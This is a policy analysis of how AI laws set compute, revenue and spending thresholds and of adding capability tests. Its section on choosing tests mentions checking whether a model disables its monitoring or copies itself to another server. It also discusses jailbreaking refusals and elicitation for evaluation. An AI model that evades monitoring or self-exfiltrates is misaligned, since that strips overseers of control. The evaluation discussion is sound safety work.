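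The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto was more skeptical of company-size tests. It compared four things a threshold can measure: the developer's size, the resources used to build a model, the model's performance in tests, and the model's impact, such as how many people use it. These measures differ in how early a developer can know the result, how easy they are to measure, and whether outsiders can verify them. The group concluded that no single measure is adequate, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

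Revenue is a practical measure because a company knows last year's figure before it trains a model, and accountants and tax authorities already check it. AI spending is harder to verify because companies don't usually report it separately. Test results are available only after training, and the number of users is known only after release.

The group's starting principle, however, was that a threshold should match the purpose of the law. A test of company size suits a law meant to spare start-ups, while a law meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability should test models for that ability. On this principle, California sensibly uses revenue to decide which companies can afford the paperwork, but legislators should not expect a revenue test to identify dangerous models.

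The group advised against using ordinary measures of company size as general thresholds for AI. It said they can miss important developers that are small, such as DeepSeek, and can cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test avoids the second problem by counting only AI spending, but it doesn't address the first. LawAI also preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level thresholds for the time being.

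### Objections to revenue and spending lines

A company's revenue is a poor measure of the risk its AI models pose. SB 53 counts everything a company and its affiliates earn, including revenue unrelated to AI, such as grocery sales. *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary written before the bill passed, cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. If one of those hospital systems trained its own frontier model, it would be subject to the full set of duties, while an AI company with revenue below $500 million would be subject only to the light ones for an identical model.

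The commentary concedes that this will rarely matter, because companies outside the AI industry will almost always license someone else's model. The compute cutoff therefore excludes the 9,100 companies. If "or" joined the cutoff to the revenue or spending test, the cutoff would no longer exclude them, and the objection would become serious.

The objection about laboratories without sales is stronger. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If such a laboratory trained a frontier model and used it only for its own research, California would require little of it beyond incident reports and honest statements about catastrophic risk. Developers must publish transparency reports only when they release a model, and only large developers must submit summaries of the risks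 from internal use. A company with no customers is also the most likely to keep its best model internal.

Fixed thresholds also give companies a reason to stay just below them. *More on SB 53* compares the revenue test to French rules that start at 50 employees and distort how firms grow. Brookings reports a worry that companies will structure their business to stay under either of California's thresholds. The risk seems much greater for compute, because training with fewer operations saves money as well as avoiding the duties, while few companies would turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework.

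A company could instead split itself into smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this, for instance through banking rules that treat companies under common control as one. They also expect evasion to be obvious when so few companies are involved. That seems right for subsidiaries, but common-control rules don't help when a large company pays an independent small one to train a model, since neither controls the other. *More on SB 53* mentions this kind of outsourcing as a general weakness of size exemptions.

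### Six cases under three designs

The table compares three clauses. The "and" clause is California's rule for the heavier duties. The "or" clause covers any company that trains a foundation model and passes either 10^26 operations or $500 million in yearly revenue. The spending clause uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion a year and has no compute test. The last two are tested on the assumption that the legislature has extended the duties to all of a covered company's foundation models.

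Z.ai and Alibaba are real companies, and the others are invented. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025. Alibaba had revenue of about $137 billion in the year to March 2025 and planned to spend more than $50 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. It used about 4.8×10^24 operations to train Qwen3-235B.

| Developer and model | "And" | "Or" | Spending alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small US company: $40 million revenue, $60 million a year on AI, model at 5×10^24 | No | No | No |
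| Laboratory without sales: $4 billion a year on AI, model at 2×10^26 | Light duties only | Yes | Yes |
| The same laboratory, with only a model at 5×10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| Z.ai, a foreign open-weight developer, assuming its models are below 10^26 | No | No | Probably not |
| Retailer: $2 billion revenue, $20 million a year on AI, shopping assistant at 10^23 | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba, for Qwen3-235B | No | Yes | Almost certainly |

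The "or" clause covers a furniture retailer's harmless shopping assistant because of the retailer's large furniture sales, but misses an efficient model from a laboratory that spends $4 billion a year. The spending clause correctly covers the laboratory and excludes the retailer. Z.ai would have to spend almost ten times its 2025 revenue to reach the spending clause's $1 billion threshold. Even if it did, a state would have trouble enforcing duties against a Chinese company whose models anyone can download.

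A better clause would use spending rather than revenue, and would cover any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or had spent at least $1 billion on general-purpose AI in the previous 12 months, counting its affiliates. The developer would have duties for all its foundation models. As in the July version of SB 53, it could exempt a model by explaining why the model posed no material catastrophic risk. The compute cutoff would still cover a developer that spent less but completed a single very large training run. Revenue could still determine which covered companies had the most expensive duties, such as outside audits, as long as a laboratory with billions to spend didn't count as small.

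The small American company would still not be covered, and lowering the spending threshold is a poor way to cover it. Training Model B costs about $8 million at V3's rates. Even with salaries and failed experiments, a company could build such a model for a small fraction of $1 billion. A $50 million threshold would cover this company, but it would also cover many start-ups whose models are not dangerous, and the next gain in efficiency would put a similar company below it again. A spending test has the same weakness as a compute test because better algorithms reduce both compute and spending, and cheaper chips reduce spending further.

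Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if very dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They suggest that if only a few companies could build such models, a separate set of rules might cover them. Otherwise governments might consider strict limits on possessing and using powerful models, but these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. The response would also include heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure from attack. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they have no very good answer on how to regulate the models themselves.

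## Letting the cutoff change over time

Spending thresholds go out of date for the same reason compute thresholds do, so a legislature can't expect any fixed number to last. It can instead let someone change the number later. Laws and bills differ on who can change it, how quickly, and whether it can be lowered as well as raised.

The 10^26 cutoff was meant to be temporary. Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report and to keep that definition up to date, and the cutoff applied only until the Secretary did so. President Trump revoked the order before that happened, and three state legislatures then wrote the interim figure into statute.

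### Who can change the figure

| Instrument | Who can change the compute figure | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce | Either | "As needed" |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency | Either | Every year from 2027 |
| California SB 53 | The Legislature, after a recommendation from the Department of Technology | Either | Recommendations due by January 1, 2027, and every year after |
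| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Either | When necessary |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Review at least every two years |

California has moved away from letting officials change the compute cutoff. Under SB 1047, an agency would have reset it every year to cover models posing a significant risk of critical harm. But a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency couldn't change that amount. At DeepSeek-V3's rates, $100 million buys about 6×10^25 operations, so a cutoff below that would have had little effect. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General revise the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power before passing the bill.

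The enacted law gives the Department of Technology only an advisory role. The department's first report doesn't appear to be out yet. If it recommended a lower cutoff in January 2027 and legislators passed a bill that year, the change would normally take effect at the start of 2028. New York and Illinois would still have the old cutoff in their own laws.

SB 53 also steers the department toward a higher threshold, because the department must recommend a definition that keeps the law focused on models at the frontier of AI development, and the largest training runs keep growing. Under SB 1047, the agency would have considered how dangerous models are instead.

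*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, identifies early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years, including which companies the law should cover. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The law will produce less useful evidence for setting the cutoff, because nearly all the evidence will come from developers above it. Companies below the cutoff may report incidents voluntarily, but the department will need other sources, such as CAISI's tests of open-weight models, to learn whether the cutoff is too high.

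The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold without new legislation, through a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, made up of member states' ministers, objects within three months (or six, if either asks for more time). Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note that the threshold can be raised or lowered. The AI Act requires an amendment when one is necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. These considerations can conflict, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and larger state-of-the-art models are a reason to raise it. So far the Commission has left the threshold at 10^25.

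### An official who can only raise it

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who "may by regulation increase" the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The provision includes no power to reduce them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review whether "an increase is warranted". Any change must go through public notice and comment, and takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published.

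The criteria for setting the thresholds don't fit the Under Secretary's power to change them. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best separates models and developers that present catastrophic risk from those that don't, taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, training costs and inflation. But when a better algorithm lets someone build the same dangerous model with fewer operations, the right response is to lower the compute threshold. If the Under Secretary learned that a model trained with 10^25 operations could guide a novice through making a virus, they could publish that finding but couldn't bring the model under the law.

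The bill's definitions make this worse. As in SB 53, only a frontier developer's frontier model can pose a "catastrophic risk", and a frontier model is one above the cutoff. Read literally, this means no model below the cutoff poses a catastrophic risk, so the Under Secretary could conclude that the law covers too much but never that it covers too little. If the Under Secretary raised the cutoff to 10^27 operations, Model A, at 2×10^26, would no longer pose a catastrophic risk under the statute, and the Secretary of Commerce could no longer use the emergency power to suspend dangerous models against it.

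Model B, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and probably Kimi K3 fall below the 10^26 threshold, so raising it would not bring them under the law. Because the bill would also displace the state frontier laws, only Congress could lower the threshold.

There are sensible reasons to let an official raise the thresholds but not lower them. The sponsors wanted narrow rulemaking authority, and few companies will complain when an official releases them from a duty. A power to lower the cutoff would let the official extend the law to companies that Congress never meant to cover. The dollar thresholds also need to rise with inflation. But Congress could allow limited reductions in the compute cutoff. It could set a floor of, say, 10^24 operations and require the official to publish evidence that models below the current cutoff have a listed dangerous capability.

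Anyone copying the clause should also correct its cross-references. The power applies to the figure in "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). The drafters evidently meant paragraph 12, since l is the twelfth letter. A court would probably read it that way, but correcting the reference would avoid a dispute.

### Why the right figure moves in two directions

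Suppose a legislature sets its cutoff at 10^26 and wants it to keep covering the same capabilities. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, the cautious estimate from earlier, the cutoff after three years should be:

10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

At a tenfold yearly fall, the cutoff would have to come down to 10^23.

Now suppose the legislature wants to keep covering only models near the top. Epoch AI assumes in its median scenario that the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. To keep the same distance from that run, the cutoff after three years should be:

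10^26 × 4.6^3 ≈ 9.7 × 10^27

The two answers differ by a factor of about 2,600, and the gap grows nearly 14-fold each year. An official told to keep the cutoff "up to date" could reasonably choose either. The 10^26 figure is already three years old, so this is a near-term problem.

The pressure will mostly be to raise the cutoff, because a fixed one covers more models every year. In April 2025, about two publicly available models were above 10^26 and about 30 were above 10^25, according to estimates that Kumar and Manning cite. The table shows how quickly forecasters expected those numbers to grow.

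| Cutoff | Forecast by | Period | Models covered | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Epoch AI | By the start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| 10^26 | Kumar and Manning | By the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| 10^26 | Epoch AI | By 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |
| 10^25 | Kumar and Manning | By the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |

Epoch AI's ranges run from a conservative scenario to an aggressive one. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off after companies finish the computing clusters already under construction. In the aggressive scenario, investment in the largest cluster reaches about $1 trillion by 2030. Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

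To make their forecast, Kumar and Manning first projected that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40% of it would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, 90% of training compute went to models at least a tenth the size of the largest.

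If Epoch AI's count grew at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it would be about 120 at the end of 2028. That is well within Kumar and Manning's range, but the two forecasts aren't fully independent evidence, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. Both also date from spring 2025, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than its predecessor. If other companies did the same, the number of models above 10^26 would be lower than forecast.

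Epoch AI concludes that any rule based on training compute must either cover a large number of models or raise its threshold over time. The large number is less of a problem for a law like SB 53, because a company with five frontier models writes one framework, and its transparency reports may differ little between models. Also, as Kumar and Manning point out, some of the models will come from developers that never offer them in the jurisdiction that passed the law.

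Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how many models a lower cutoff would add. Historically, each tenfold band of model sizes received about ten times as much of the total compute as the band below it, so each band contained about the same number of models. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year in the top band. Lowering the cutoff from 10^26 to 3.7×10^24 operations would add about 1.4 bands, or about 20 models a year. The real number would be higher because the database misses many smaller models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations but counted only 156 as notable, and it thought the full total could be four times its projections. If the same correction applied here, the lower cutoff would add about 80 models a year.

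An agency could easily read 80 short notices a year, but reviewing 80 full risk assessments would take far more staff, and most of the models would turn out to be harmless. Whether a lower cutoff is practical therefore depends on what developers have to do after crossing it.

### Cutoffs tied to the largest training run

Kumar and Manning also consider a cutoff that moves by itself. A law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date:

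cutoff = largest training run / 10

When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, this rule would have put the cutoff at about 4.6×10^25, a tenth of Grok 3's estimated compute. It would have covered GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4×10^25, but not Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8×10^25. The cutoff would rise as the largest run grew.

For a law about the most advanced models, such a rule is better than a fixed cutoff of 10^26. It would keep the workload steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35, while the number above a fixed cutoff would increase every year. Officials would not have to decide when to raise the cutoff, and companies would have less reason to lobby for a particular number.

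It is a poor rule for a law about dangerous models, because the cutoff rises while the compute needed for any given danger falls. Suppose the largest run so far used 10^27 operations. The cutoff is then 10^26, which covers Model A but not Model B. If the largest run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the cutoff passes 2×10^26 after five and a half months. Another company could then train an exact copy of Model A, with the same ability to help make a virus, and have no duties under the law.

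Even a law aimed at leading models could miss some of them. The cutoff is based on the largest training run *to date*, so it never falls. If the leading companies switched to smaller, more efficient runs, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5, their best models could fall below a cutoff set by an older, less efficient model. A single company could also raise the cutoff for everyone with one enormous run, even if that run didn't produce a good model.

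Developers would lose some certainty as well. To know whether the law covers a model, a company would need to know how much compute its largest competitor had used, and leading companies usually keep that secret. A competitor's announcement could also change the cutoff during a training run. An agency could solve most of these problems by collecting the figures in confidence, publishing one cutoff each January and applying it to every run that starts that year.

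### Two figures instead of one

One threshold can't follow two targets, so a drafter could set two thresholds. Crossing the upper one, which could be a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, would trigger the expensive duties, such as audits and published frameworks. Crossing the lower one would require only a short notice to the agency and a cheap check for dangerous abilities, and this threshold would fall over time.

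The lower figure could fall on a schedule written into the law. If it started at 10^25 and fell threefold each year, it would be 3.3×10^24 after one year, low enough to cover Model B, and 1.1×10^24 after two. Developers can plan around a schedule, and it works even if the agency is short of staff or under pressure to do nothing. But nobody knows the right rate. Threefold is at the low end of the published estimates, so this schedule would probably be too slow. The agency should be able to speed it up or pause it after publishing its evidence.

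The schedule would also need a floor. At V3's rates, 10^24 operations cost about $1.6 million, which a well-funded university laboratory might spend. Below that, having to file even a short notice would be a nuisance to many researchers. Some dangerous models may eventually be built with less compute than the floor, and then no compute threshold will help much.

### The dispute over 10^25

In the autumn of 2026, the choice of cutoff became part of a public argument about federal law. In June, Anthropic (2026) had published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals that would cover developers that build models requiring more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

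On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

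David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticized the draft in a post the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), which quotes the post, reports that the draft treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems. Sacks asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

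Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again appealed for federal legislation. Leading models use about 10^27 operations, Sacks said, so the proposed line is about 100 times too low to single them out (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He argued that smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay for safeguards designed for much more advanced systems, a cost that established companies could absorb more easily. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

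Sacks's figure for the leading models is plausible. Grok 3 had already used an estimated 4.6×10^26 operations in early 2025, and the largest runs have grown severalfold a year. He is also right that a start-up could reach 10^25, since a run that size costs about $16 million at V3's rates. If the bill applied to everyone above that threshold, the duties in Anthropic's framework, such as a risk report every six months and regular outside evaluation, would heavily burden a start-up.

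The framework's size test would prevent most of this, because a company with $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget is not a struggling start-up. Sacks's objection is strong only if the bill drops that test. Even then, "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration. Kumar and Manning's highest estimate for the end of 2028 is 306 models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide, and many developers will have made several of them.

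Both sides have an interest in the answer. Venture capitalists make money from start-ups, and Anthropic already does much of what the framework would require, so new rules would cost it less than they would a smaller competitor.

Anthropic bases its thresholds on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". This reasoning is about the absolute harm a model could do, so training a model with 100 times less compute than the leading models doesn't show that it is safe. Kimi K3, which completed an attack on a simulated company network, was probably trained with only about 2×10^25 operations. Anthropic says that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall over time, and it wants a government agency to review the coverage criteria at least once a year. Its framework leaves open whether the agency could then change the criteria itself.

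AI safety advocates, by contrast, attacked the draft as too weak, mainly for reasons other than its compute figure. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though better on company security. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would have to consider the harm that blocking it would cause the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

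The draft would thus cover more models than the FRONTIER Act. By Kumar and Manning's median projections, a 10^25 cutoff would cover about twice as many models as a 10^26 cutoff by the end of 2028. But the draft would give the government less power over the models it covers, and a low cutoff achieves little if the duties it triggers are weak.

Hashim calls the draft "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state frontier laws, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, argued that if Congress overrides many state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can evolve. That criticism applies equally to the FRONTIER Act's compute cutoff, which can only rise.

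Anthropic promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws. Cimino also said it was probably time to reconsider the "risk thresholds", meaning the casualty and dollar-damage figures copied from California's definition of catastrophic risk. He did not offer to change the compute threshold.

Lowering the cutoff from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset 2.1 years of efficiency gains at the threefold rate and one year at the tenfold rate. More than three years have passed since President Biden's order introduced 10^26, so Anthropic's figure of 10^25 is still too high to cover everything the original was meant to cover. That figure is also twice the compute used to train Model B, so a developer that had trained only B would have no duties under Anthropic's framework. If the developer also had a model above 10^25, its risk reports would have to cover every model it offers to outsiders, including B.

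## Adding a capability test behind the compute cutoff

A compute cutoff low enough to cover Model B would also cover many harmless models. A law can instead keep its cutoff and add a capability test for models below it. The EU already has such a rule in force. California's legislature drafted one in 2024 and dropped it, and in August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation proposed a capability definition for the whole United States.

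### How the EU can designate a model below 10^25

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as one with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. A model also counts if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, whatever its training compute. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

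Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. Some describe how the developer built the model, including its parameters, training data and compute (Prighter, *Annex XIII*). Others cover benchmark results, autonomy, tool access and number of users (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The European Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive. This helps with a model like B, which would seem unremarkable if judged by its compute alone.

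The EU AI Act's capability standard rises as the most advanced models improve. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say this is not a fixed level. A model that can guide a novice through making a virus might qualify this year because no other model does it better, but an identical model released in two years might not qualify if other models have surpassed it by then.

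The Commission also has to find these models itself. Under the guidelines, only compute triggers the duty to notify. The Commission could add a benchmark by delegated act but appears not to have done so, so Model B could get the highest score on every benchmark without its developer having to notify the Commission. But the guidelines treat most language models above 10^23 operations as general-purpose models, so the developer must already keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Many open-source models are exempt from that duty, though anyone can download and test them. The state laws have no such lower tier.

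The European Commission appears not to have designated any model under the AI Act by early December 2026. Its August announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), names none. The 60-member scientific panel is still new and held its second regular meeting on November 23, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission did designate ChatGPT in August, but under the Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on online services with very large numbers of users (Stanciuc, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026). That decision doesn't depend on what the underlying model can do.

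### How a developer above 10^25 can contest its status

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the developer use that notice to argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is still in training. Its duties continue while the Commission decides.

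A capability test might benefit developers of models like Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the compute threshold but mostly did worse than DeepSeek-V3. If Meta released a similar model today, it could easily show that the most advanced models are far better. The Commission would also consider how far the model exceeded the threshold, and Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was almost four times the threshold.

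Safeguards do not exempt a model. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents is still covered if it could answer them without its safeguards, because someone might get around the refusals.

Below the threshold, the burden is on the Commission. A designated developer's extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision if it has new reasons.

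### Why California dropped SB 1047's performance clause

An early version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others that could reasonably be expected to have "similar performance capabilities", in the words of the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The May 16, 2024 version, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, was more exact and covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to perform at least as well as a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations.

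Fixing the year meant that the clause would adjust itself as methods improved. Two and a half years later, the compute needed to match a 10^26-operation model of mid-2024 would be one of these, depending on whether it falls threefold or tenfold a year:

10^26 / 3^2.5 ≈ 6.4 × 10^24

10^26 / 10^2.5 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23

At V3's rates, those runs would cost about $10 million and $500,000. The clause would probably have covered Model B. It would also have covered DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has overtaken Grok 3.

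This reach was the main reason for dropping the clause. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports a concern that the bill would eventually cover smaller models with similar general ability, even if they scored lower on any given benchmark. Senator Wiener replaced the clause with the $100 million cost requirement in the next version of the bill, dated June 5. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said the change severely weakened the bill.

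The critics were right that the clause would cover ever cheaper models. That could be an advantage in a law against catastrophic harm, but only if those models were dangerous, which a general benchmark can't establish. Developers would also have had to compare their models with one that nobody could test, because no model trained with 10^26 operations was on the market in 2024.

### The proposal for a CAISI definition

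The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct CAISI to develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks covered by frontier AI laws. CAISI would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly. It already tests open-weight models such as V4-Pro and Kimi K3, so it has some of the necessary expertise.

| Text | What a model must match | Who decides | Status |
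|---|---|---|---|
| EU designation | The capabilities or impact of the most advanced models | European Commission | In force, apparently unused |
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | The general performance of a 2024 model trained with over 10^26 operations | The developer at first, by reasonable expectation | Dropped in June 2024 |
| Center for Data Innovation | Capabilities relevant to the risks the laws address | CAISI, after consulting industry | Proposal |

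Of the three, the CAISI definition would fit a catastrophic-risk law best because it would measure dangerous abilities directly. But the Center for Data Innovation also wants the category to cover relatively few models. If efficient training spreads a dangerous ability to hundreds of models, CAISI can't keep the category small and also cover every model with that ability, so Congress would have to decide which aim comes first.

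### Choosing the tests

A drafter should start from the harms that the statute names, because each needs its own test.

For biological weapons, evaluators could give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, then compare how well they do on a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. This comparison would fit SB 53, which excludes information that people could find elsewhere. Such trials are slow and expensive, so a written test could first screen out models that know little biology. For cyberattacks, evaluators can test models on a simulated network, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. For loss of control, they can check whether a model working on a long task disables its monitoring or copies itself to another server.

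The statute should describe the ability and let an agency choose the tests, because tests become less useful as models improve. DeepSeek's scores on GPQA Diamond rose from 59% to 90% in the sixteen months between V3 and V4-Pro. Once a benchmark is nearly saturated, it can no longer show which of two strong models is more capable.

Public questions also leak into training data, so a model may have seen the answers. V4-Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond but fell far behind it on a private programming test. Leaked questions may not explain the difference, since the tests cover different subjects. The agency should still keep some of its questions secret, and it could publish samples so that developers know roughly what to expect.

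### Setting a score

Any passing score has a margin of error. Suppose a law covers models that answer at least 60% of 200 questions correctly. For a model whose true rate is exactly 60%, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.068

The model's score could easily be anywhere from 53% to 67%. The agency should retest models in that range with new questions so that a company's legal duties don't depend on luck.

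Rare successes are harder to measure. If Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts at the simulated network attack reflects its true rate, another ten attempts would have a 35% chance of producing no successes. Evaluators would need 29 attempts to reduce that chance below 5%.

A low score may also reflect weak elicitation, meaning the evaluators didn't try hard enough to draw the ability out. They may have limited how long the model could reason, denied it ordinary hacking tools, or counted a refusal as inability. Refusals reveal little about what a determined user could get, as CAISI's jailbreak tests of DeepSeek's models showed. Evaluators should test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and give it the tools and reasoning time an attacker could obtain. They should also try inexpensive fine-tuning, since a small set of examples like s1-32B's can greatly improve a narrow skill.

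### Deciding who tests

The developer can test earliest and knows the model best, but it has a reason to test lightly if a high score brings new duties. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that developers in the EU still judge what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and needn't disclose these judgments as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Disclosure would help, but a company could still end its tests just before it found something.

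A government can check the developer's work if it has access. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office is also considering outside testers. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about their qualifications and independence, and in its *Call for participants*, the Commission seeks expert advice on embedded evaluations.

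No agency could thoroughly test every model. Developers of models trained above a low compute floor, perhaps 10^24 operations, could run a short standard screening test and report the result. The agency would then test the high-scoring models and a random sample of the rest, to discourage careless screening.

### Capabilities that appear late

Even an honest developer can't be sure before training whether a capability test will cover its model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped well above chance at about 2×10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. But all-or-nothing scoring can be appropriate for cyberattacks, because a nearly successful attack may do no damage.

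A fair law would therefore start the duties when the developer learns the test result, and wouldn't penalize the developer for having trained the model. But this delay means a thief could copy the weights before anyone discovers that they need protection.

Some abilities become known only after release, when users give a model new tools or fine-tune it. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can respond to a designation by tightening safeguards or withdrawing the model. Designating an open-weight model would lead to a risk assessment and perhaps a warning to hospitals or software companies, but the company couldn't recall the copies already in use. Testing before release therefore matters most for open-weight models.

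### A small company under both designs

The small American company from the revenue and spending comparison has $40 million in revenue and trained a model with 5×10^24 operations. Suppose the model is as good as Model A at guiding a novice through making a virus.

If a law uses only a compute cutoff, the company knows before training that it is far below the cutoff. It has no duties under the state frontier laws, even if a researcher later publishes proof of what the model can do.

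That proof could bring the model under the law through designation. If the company offers the model in the EU, the scientific panel could alert the Commission, which would consider the company's documentation and the test results. If the Commission designated the model, the company would have all the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, with no revenue test to exempt it. Its best defense would be that the leading models are now much better, which could succeed because the EU's standard compares a model with the most advanced ones.

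A state could avoid that defense by designating models that reach a fixed level of dangerous capability. California would also have to extend its definition of catastrophic risk to designated models and set separate duties for their developers. Otherwise a company this small would owe only the light duties of the lower tier. A duty to assess and reduce the specific danger found in testing would be more useful, and cheaper for the company than a full framework.

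The company could then sue under the First Amendment, arguing that the state had singled out its model because of its output about biology. A compute trigger largely avoids that argument. A capability test reaches efficient models more directly than any other repair, but it exposes the law to that argument, especially when the test measures weapons capabilities. A legislature that accepts this risk should make the designation power severable, so that the compute cutoff stays in force if a court strikes the power down.
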